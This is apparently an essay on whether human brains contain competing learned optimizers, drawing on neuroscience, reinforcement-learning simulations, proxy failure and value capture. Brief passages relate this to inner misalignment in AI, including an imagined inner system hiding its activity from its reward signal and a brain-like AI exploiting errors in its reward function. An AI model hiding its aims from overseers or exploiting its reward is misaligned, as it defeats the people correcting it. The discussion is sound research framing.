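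A brain with one valuation system can make the same choices as a brain with two, so neuroscientists looked for the difference in brain activity. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people as they chose between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount later. According to Foxall, considering immediate rewards activated regions involved in emotion, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, while considering later rewards activated the lateral prefrontal cortex and a part of the parietal cortex related to quantitative reasoning. McClure and colleagues concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards.

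In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher published a different explanation. People usually value immediate rewards more, so a region that tracked the value of all rewards, immediate or delayed, would also be most active when one was immediate. To test the two explanations, they had people choose on every trial between $20 immediately and a larger amount later, and they varied the larger amount and its delay. They estimated from each person's choices how quickly delay reduced a reward's value. An impatient system should discount delayed rewards more steeply than the person does. But activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex tracked the value implied by each person's choices, whether the person was patient or impatient.

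This is strong evidence against the claim that those regions track the value of immediate rewards only. The brain could still contain competing valuation systems, because a scanner averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and two intermingled groups with different discount rates could together produce a signal that matches the person's overall rate. But if the groups are intermingled in this way, the scans no longer give us any reason to believe there are two.

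Kable and Glimcher's later work also conflicts with Ainslie's formula. In 2010, they reported that people were about as impatient when the earliest reward was 60 days away as when it was immediate. The formula predicts that adding 60 days to both options would make people much more patient. In at least some experiments, people may instead measure delay from the earliest reward on offer, but other researchers have found the preference reversals that Ainslie predicts.

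Lateral prefrontal cortex does seem to contribute to self-control, even if it doesn't compute a more patient valuation of its own. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters as they chose foods. In dieters with good self-control, a single value signal in medial prefrontal cortex reflected both health and taste, whereas in the others it reflected mainly taste. Lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when dieters used self-control, and it appeared to influence the value signal. The following year, Bernd Figner and colleagues disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often but didn't rate them as more attractive. The region may therefore help people act on a valuation made elsewhere in the brain.

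### How planning and habit compete for one reward

Planning and habit can pull someone toward different actions even if both serve the same reward. A 2005 model by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan shows how. In the model, both systems estimate how much reward an action will lead to in the long run. Each also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, and the system with the more certain estimate controls the action.

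The planner has the advantage at first because it can combine a few facts immediately. But each consequence it predicts adds some error, and more experience doesn't remove all of it. The habit system has almost no information at first and improves with every trial. As a simplified example, suppose the planner's estimate has a variance of 1 and the habit system's has a variance of 16/n after n trials. The habit system's variance is 4 after four trials and 0.25 after 64. Control passes to it after the sixteenth trial, when its variance falls below the planner's.

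This explains why rats tested while full kept pressing the food lever but seldom opened the flap. Opening the flap is only one step from eating, so the planner is less prone to error there than at the lever, which is further away, and can keep control. The model also predicts that long practice should turn people's planned actions into habits, but de Wit and colleagues failed to find this in five experiments. Its account of which system controls behavior may need changing for humans, but the point about goals doesn't depend on that account.

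If the woman hears that the bakery has burned down and still feels inclined to turn at the junction, her two systems have different estimates of where the reward is, but both are directed at the same reward. Two thermometers can likewise give different readings for a room, and the difference has nothing to do with how warm the room should be. Keramati and Gutkin explain the addict's "self-described mistake" in the same way, except that the drug has inflated some of the estimates of reward.

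Regier and Redish describe four systems that select actions: reflexes, innate behaviours that an animal learns to produce in particular situations, practised sequences of movement, and deliberation. They also warn against treating every automatic system as the impulsive half of a divided self. An experienced fire chief acts without deliberating, but her decisions aren't impulsive. Only deliberation searches through possible outcomes, so a brain could contain all four systems, with plenty of conflict between them, and still have only one optimizer in the strict sense.

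### When each need has its own learner

Hunger and thirst are a harder case because the goals themselves differ. A standard reinforcement learner combines all its needs into a single reward. Zack Dulberg and colleagues at Princeton asked whether an agent might do better with a separate learner for each need. Their main results are in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), and their earlier conference paper, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), describes the basic design.

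In the 2022 simulations, an agent moved around a grid with four resources, such as water and sugar, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had an internal level for each resource, which ideally stayed at 5. Each level started at 0.5, rose when the agent found that resource and otherwise fell slowly. The agent could see only the squares around it, so if it stayed beside the water, its other levels ran down.

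The single learner got a reward whenever its overall need fell. If h<sub>i</sub> is the level of resource i, its overall need was

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i |5 - h_i|^4}.$$

Raising the fourth power makes the agent care most about its most neglected need. If one level is 3 too low and another is 1 too low, D is about 9.1. Correcting the first by one unit brings D down to 4.1, but correcting the second by one unit barely changes it. In the divided agent, each of four learners was rewarded only for reducing its own need. The agent then added up the value that the learners gave each move and took the move with the highest total:

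$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i(a).$$

For instance, if the water learner values a step left at 5 and a step right at 1, while the sugar learner values them at 0 and 3, the agent goes left because the total is 5 for left and 4 for right. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the divided one didn't have the advantage of a bigger network.

The single learner did well only if it spent long enough moving at random at the start. The divided agent did as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost no random movement. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because pursuing one need also helps the agent explore for the others. When thirst brings the agent across the grid to water, the sugar learner gets information about places it would never have sent the agent, and may learn that there is sugar nearby.

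Halfway through, the researchers also fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered before. The single learner became much worse at managing the other three needs and didn't clearly recover, while the divided agent was almost unaffected. This makes sense because the unusual level affected the single learner's only set of values, whereas three of the divided agent's four learners could have learned to ignore it. The 2023 paper confirmed both advantages in a variety of environments and also found that the divided agent coped better as the number of needs increased.

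These results give a plausible reason why evolution might have favoured some division. An animal that explores only by wandering at random wastes time and may get eaten. If its needs take it to different places anyway, it does some exploring as a side effect. But the divided agent was compared with only one standard type of single learner, in a small artificial world, and a learner with built-in curiosity might do as well. Dividing an agent also has a drawback, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars analysed in 2003. When learners of this type share an agent, each estimates the value of a move as if it will choose all the later moves too. The water learner's estimates don't account for interference from the sugar learner, so they tend to be too optimistic.

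The divided agent isn't a case of inner misalignment either. Dulberg and colleagues built the division in, so it didn't arise from learning, and each learner pursued the reward it was given. The learners also store values and don't search. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action, but in the 2022 version this competition consists of adding four numbers, which must be on the same scale. If brains are built this way, we might find both separate valuations of each need and, closer to the choice, the kind of overall value signal that Kable and Glimcher reported.

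### Wanting not to want something

Some conflicts are about the desires themselves. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish he didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who made such *second-order desires* famous in 1971, thought they were part of what distinguishes persons from other animals. They are hard to explain with Ainslie's theory. A review of his work, reposted by the blogger archerships, objects that discount curves record only what someone prefers at each moment. A curve can show that the smoker will want a cigarette at noon and regret it at one, but not that he disapproves of the craving while he has it.

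Byrnes explains internal conflict without adding another agent. In his model, the value function assesses thoughts, and a person can think about himself as well as about cigarettes. The thought of smoking might have a value of +3, while the thought of being someone who can't go an hour without a cigarette might have a value of −4. Whether the smoker lights up depends partly on which thought he has in mind. Both values come from the same function, but the smoker describes the first as a craving and the second as reflecting what he really wants.

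Byrnes thinks these thoughts about oneself get their value mostly from pride and shame before others. People find it innately rewarding to be admired by those they admire, and painful to be looked down on by them. After enough experience, just imagining their reaction produces some of the feeling. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he distinguishes rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world from rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. He believes human social instincts involve the second kind. This is how a smoker can feel ashamed of a craving he has never acted on or mentioned to anyone.

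The account explains why people disown some desires and not others that are just as strong. Few people are ashamed of wanting to see their children, however much it interferes with their work. The account also predicts that someone who moves to a group with different standards will gradually change which desires feel like his own, as the man who joined a strict religion did with gambling.

Pride can't fully explain the wish to be rid of a desire. Someone who expects smoking to kill him has good reason to want the craving gone even if everybody he admires smokes. An ordinary planner will notice that a desire would interfere with its other goals and look for ways to weaken it. Byrnes can accept this, since he says only that pride and shame explain most of these wishes. Researchers could measure how much they explain by comparing how strongly people want to lose two equally harmful desires,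 one considered shameful and one that nobody looks down on.

Ainslie's personal rules may also depend on pride more than his formula suggests. He observes that people experience their strongest commitments as traits of character, such as not being the kind of person who gets drunk. In his account, a lapse does harm by making future sobriety less likely. Byrnes's account implies that it also hurts immediately, because the drinker has to think of himself as someone who drinks. Under both accounts, the drinker can feel contempt for part of himself even if he has only one planner.

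### What a second optimizer would look like

Most everyday conflicts don't require more than one optimizer. A reward whose value rises sharply as it gets near is enough to explain procrastination and broken diets. A single planner can weigh two innate drives, as when a parent is torn between sleep and a crying baby, or two learned values, as when a violinist is torn between touring and her marriage. When someone drives to his old office on the first day of a new job, the conflict is between a plan and a habit.

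Inconsistent preferences don't show that a person contains several agents. *Why Subagents?* points out that a market of several traders can end up with different holdings at the same prices, because its history determines which traders have become rich. A person whose choices depend on her history might work the same way. But the essay also notes that we can always describe such a system as having a hidden internal state. If a woman chooses tea after a quiet morning and whisky after a bad one, she may contain two agents whose influence varies, or she may have one set of preferences that depends on her mood.

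Better evidence would have to come from observing each supposed optimizer as it plans. Suppose researchers train rats to collect blue tokens in one room and red tokens in another, and exchange both for food. They then put both kinds of token in a maze whose corridors keep changing, so the rats can't rely on habit. If the rats had a separate learned optimizer for each colour, one group of neurons should plan routes to the blue tokens and another should plan routes to the red ones. With the first group silenced, the rats should still be able to plan routes to the red tokens.

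That result alone wouldn't be enough, because the silenced neurons might only have stored how much a blue token was worth. The researchers could check by giving the rat a new reason to want blue tokens while the neurons were still silent, for instance by letting it trade them for water when it was thirsty. A rat with one general planner should start finding routes to the tokens again once it learned their new value. If the rat clearly wanted the tokens and could walk to one in plain sight, but could no longer find a route to one behind a wall, it would have lost a planner and not just a preference. Blocking synaptic change in those neurons during the sessions with blue tokens could then show whether training had built this planner.

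## Whether continuing reward corrects learned goals

If experiments like this one found second planners in ordinary brains, we would have to explain why they do so little damage. In the 2020 discussion, Scholl was surprised that people function so well if learned optimizers are common in their brains. He wrote that such minds might always have died from pursuing their own goals, or might have ended up pursuing things with no recognizable relation to reward, and he wondered how evolution had prevented this.

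People clearly learn to want things that aren't innately rewarding, such as rare stamps, and few of them ruin themselves over it. That needs explaining even if learned optimizers in the strict sense are rare or don't exist.

The definition of ruin also matters. Scholl first meant death, but agreed when another participant suggested that a life with systematically low reward from the dopamine system made more sense. By that standard, a woman who lives to ninety pursuing some goal without joy also counts as ruined, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

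### Why a harmful goal might not last

Kaj Sotala replied that the process that produces the inner learner also keeps correcting it. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory, slow learning favours a prefrontal learner because that learner is good at getting reward. If circumstances change and the learner gets less reward, slow learning adjusts it. Evolution needs many generations to correct a mismatch, but Sotala thought the brain's slow process works over days. He expected people to become overspecialized, like an old man whose strategies suit the society of his youth, but not to acquire unrecognizable goals.

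This is plausible, but the simulations don't test it. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested their networks, they usually froze the weights, which switched off the correcting process. "Days" may also be optimistic, since Hattori and colleagues' mice took weeks to get good at choosing between two spouts. Scholl's doubt was that the inner learner might come to pursue its own estimate of reward, which could then drift from the reward itself.

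Sotala conceded that a more elaborate learned structure might take longer to correct. He then gave a counterexample to his own argument, that unusual sexual fetishes generally appear early in life and don't get corrected.

Fetishes may be less of a problem for Sotala's argument than he feared. Someone aroused by shoes still gets sexual reward, so his brain has little to correct. A strange goal can persist if it brings about as much reward as the alternatives. Sotala's argument therefore predicts that most odd goals in adults will lose them little reward, which would explain why collecting stamps is much more common than refusing to drink water.

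Another commenter compared people to governments, which often pursue ends they were not set up to serve. Russia went through a revolution, a civil war and purges, but its state still defended its territory and sought influence abroad. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with a functioning state or, in a person's case, a living and capable body. Keeping the person healthy would therefore help a misaligned part of the brain achieve its own goals.

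This argument works only if the part plans ahead, and a drinking habit involves no planning to avoid liver damage. The argument also fits badly with anorexia, Scholl's favourite candidate, because anything that planned for thinness over decades should keep the person alive. It also explains only survival, and a gambler can live a long time after losing everything else he cared about.

Some protection may come from signals that are hard to reason away. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as nested optimizers, in which a slow but reliable outer process keeps a faster inner one in check. A company can plan however it likes, but it goes bankrupt if its plans keep losing money. Pain may play this role in a person. A cook may be sure that a pan has cooled, but she drops it if it burns her. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly,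 even when they understand the danger. Thirst and tiredness similarly interrupt someone absorbed in a single goal, but none of these signals would warn a man that he is neglecting his children.

### Goals that protect themselves

The participant who suggested the low-reward standard thought that the prefrontal cortex can't easily "divorce" itself from the dopamine system, because dopamine should gradually weaken any pattern of behaviour that brings little reward. But the participant also thought such a pattern might persist, and gave the example of an ascetic in a group of ascetics.

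Suppose a feast is worth 3 to him, the shame of breaking his fast is worth −4, and the group's approval for fasting is worth 1. Feasting then totals −1 and fasting +1, so reward now favours the fast. There is no inner misalignment in Byrnes's sense, because the man's values match the rewards available to him in that group. He would find a mismatch only if he left it.

One commenter observed that religious groups often keep their members away from temptation. Dopamine can't reinforce an alternative that nobody tries, so modest rewards for the approved behaviour are enough to maintain it. The commenter thought a person could also avoid temptation alone, though a community makes it easier.

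An animal can protect a learned response in this way without intending to. In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported on dogs that had learned to jump a barrier when a signal warned of a severe shock. After the experimenters turned off the shock, the dogs typically went on jumping for another 200 trials. A dog that jumps as soon as it gets the signal never discovers that staying is now safe. Exposure therapy for OCD removes this protection by getting the patient to stay in the feared situation.

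Scholl suspected that correction would get harder as the inner system became more capable. He imagined a prefrontal cortex that hid its activity from the dopamine system, or sent it signals that brought reward regardless of what the cortex was pursuing. If this applies to people, good planners should have more goals that reward can't correct. But Gillan and colleagues found compulsive symptoms more often in people who seemed to plan less. This evidence comes only from humans, though, and Scholl was partly worried about much more powerful systems.

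### Where proxies come from

Scholl's examples also included goodharting, or chasing a proxy that no longer tracks what it stood for. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call this *proxy failure* and argue that it is an inherent risk in any system with goals. Whether continuing reward can fix it depends on where the proxy came from.

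Continuing reward doesn't correct a proxy that evolution built into the reward itself. Sweetness is one such proxy, and more experience of reward only makes a person better at finding sweet food. Byrnes describes the same danger for a future brain-like AI in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Continuing reward would make such a system worse, because its motivations would fit its reward function more and more closely until it also exploited the function's errors.

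Money is a learned proxy. A banknote means nothing to a baby but later becomes attractive because of what it buys. If the currency collapses, people stop wanting it within weeks, because every attempt to spend it fails. Praise is harder to classify. Byrnes thinks approval is innately rewarding, but a child has to learn that a gold star means approval.

Institutions are a third source of proxies, because they publish scores and rankings. People who pursue a score didn't choose what it measures, and may not be the ones harmed when it measures badly. If a teacher drills her class for a test and their results improve, she gets the credit immediately, but her students may not discover until years later that they can't write an essay.

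### How a signal comes to be worth pursuing

A *conditioned reinforcer* is a signal that has become rewarding through its association with something else. In the 1930s, B. F. Skinner repeatedly gave rats food just after they heard the click of the food dispenser. He then gave them a lever that produced the click but no food. The rats learned to press it, so the click alone was enough to reinforce a new behavior. Without food, they later gradually stopped pressing.

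The decline in such behaviour when reward stops is called *extinction*, and it is the most direct evidence that experience corrects learned values. But extinction often leaves the original learning in place. In 1983, Mark Bouton and David King taught rats to fear a tone by following it with shocks in one chamber. They played the tone without shocks in a different chamber until the rats seemed to lose their fear. When they returned the rats to the first chamber, the rats feared the tone again. The rats had apparently learned that the tone was safe in the second chamber without unlearning that it was dangerous in the first. Similarly, a former smoker may feel no urge to smoke for years, then feel it again when he walks into his old bar.

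Sometimes even frequent reward doesn't correct the mistake. Many animals approach and touch a cue for food as if it were food, which psychologists call *sign-tracking*. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams showed pigeons a lit key for a few seconds before giving them grain. If a pigeon pecked the key, the light went out and it got no grain on that trial. Pecking never earned grain, but the pigeons kept doing it and lost a lot of food.

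A simple model shows how reward could maintain such an error. Suppose that the pigeon pecks with probability p, that grain has a value of 1, and that the value V of the light settles at the proportion of trials that end with grain:

$$V = 1 - p.$$

If the pigeon also pecks more when the light is more valuable, say with p = V, then p and V both settle at 0.5. Each time the pigeon holds back, it gets grain, which makes the light more attractive and pecking more likely. The pigeon ends up losing half of its food, however long the training continues.

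The pigeons are goodharting, because they pursue a proxy at the expense of what it stood for. But pecking at a light doesn't require search, so they are a poor example of a misaligned optimizer.

### Value capture

People can also adopt a proxy that someone else has designed. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with one of his relatives. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met the day's target on their Fitbit step counters. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps were more important than art or friendship.

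He defines *value capture* by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings present them with an explicit, usually simplified version of some value. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning about that part of life, without being adapted to their circumstances.

Using a Fitbit doesn't meet the third condition if the person stays in charge of it. A woman who wants to feel less stiff might aim for 8,000 steps a day, check after a few months whether she does feel less stiff, and try swimming if she doesn't. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy. He has heard many people say they started this way and realized years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

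Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how a magazine's rankings affected American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, which made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to assume that the highest-ranked school was the best. Some were responding sensibly to employers who cared about the rankings, but Nguyen thinks most had come to care about rank for its own sake.

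The incentives were weaker for a United Nations index of human development. Its creators warned that it grossly oversimplified the quality of life, and no concrete reward depended on a country's ranking, but governments still became very invested in their rankings. Officials presumably enjoy prestige, however, so this case doesn't show that a metric can hold people's interest without any reward.

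Capture can also be hard to detect by asking people what they value. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth but judge each of her articles by its citation count. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the metric now determines how she applies her values but not how she describes them.

Nguyen thinks people can normally correct their values by living with them. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he treats interest and boredom as evidence of whether a goal suits someone. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He began instead to look for elegant climbs and to move with as much control as he could, and soon he came home from climbing trips feeling restored.

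This is a good example of experience changing a learned goal. It also suggests why experience might not change a captured one. A step counter rewards a walk the same day, while the harm from cancelling dinner with friends may take years to become obvious.

### The writer with no readers

A goal may also last because reward rarely affects it. In his exchange with Scholl, Byrnes imagined the writer who loves good sentences as a hermit, who might spend years trying to come up with clever phrases with no outside evidence that they were worth the effort.

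To see why the frequency of feedback matters, suppose that a phrase has a learned value of V<sub>0</sub> but now brings a reward of r. If each reader's reaction corrects a fraction α of the error, the value after k reactions is

$$V_k = r + (V_0 - r)(1 - \alpha)^k.$$

With V<sub>0</sub> = 5, r = 0 and α = 0.1, the value falls below 0.5 after 22 reactions. That would take about three weeks for a columnist who gets a reaction every day, and 44 years for a novelist who gets one every two years. Real writers can learn much faster by thinking about an editor's comments, but the hermit has no editor.

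Unlike Skinner's rats, for whom the absence of food after the click was informative, the hermit doesn't expect a reader, so he isn't disappointed when none appears. In Byrnes's model, a learned value doesn't change just because innate circuits provide no feedback on it.

Byrnes's later essay *Social drives 2* (2025) complicates the example. He suspects that many people get a faint reward from imagined approval thousands of times a day. If so, the hermit may be getting reward after all, from readers who exist only in his head. Suppose that for every real reaction worth −5, he imagines 50 admiring ones worth 0.2 each. His average reward is then

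$$\frac{50 \times 0.2 - 5}{51} \approx 0.1,$$

which is still slightly positive. In that case, even a regular supply of bad reviews might not stop him.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a bad review would also affect what he imagines. The figure of thousands is Byrnes's guess. But the remedy depends on which version of the story is right. If the hermit lacks feedback, he needs readers. If he is motivated by imagined praise, it might be enough for him to learn that the novelist he most admires can't stand clever phrases.

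### When correction works

Correction is most reliable when reward comes often and clearly depends on the goal. A cook who has started to use too much salt can correct the habit because he tastes the soup every day and sees bowls come back half full. But frequent feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. A dieter who hates the number on his bathroom scale may learn to avoid the scale rather than eat less, because the bad feeling comes right after he steps on it and long before his next meal.

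Avoidance is a more serious obstacle because it can preserve a mistake indefinitely, even one that reward would correct at once. A man who fears dogs and crosses the road whenever he sees one may never meet a friendly dog, so his recovery depends on something getting him to stay on the same side of the road.

Other people can help or hinder the correction of a learned goal. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. Byrnes says that people care mainly about the opinions of their friends and those they admire, which is why a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. A group can therefore sustain a goal with very little outside support if each member values it because the others do. Someone who changes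 groups can lose the goal through the same mechanism.

The sociologist Lee Robins found a case of learned goals weakening after such a move when she followed American soldiers who had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam. About half used narcotics again after coming home, but only about 12% became addicted again within three years, so avoiding the drug doesn't fully explain the low relapse rate. But the men had left behind the war and the cheap heroin as well as the other soldiers, so we can't tell from the study how much of the change was due to new company.
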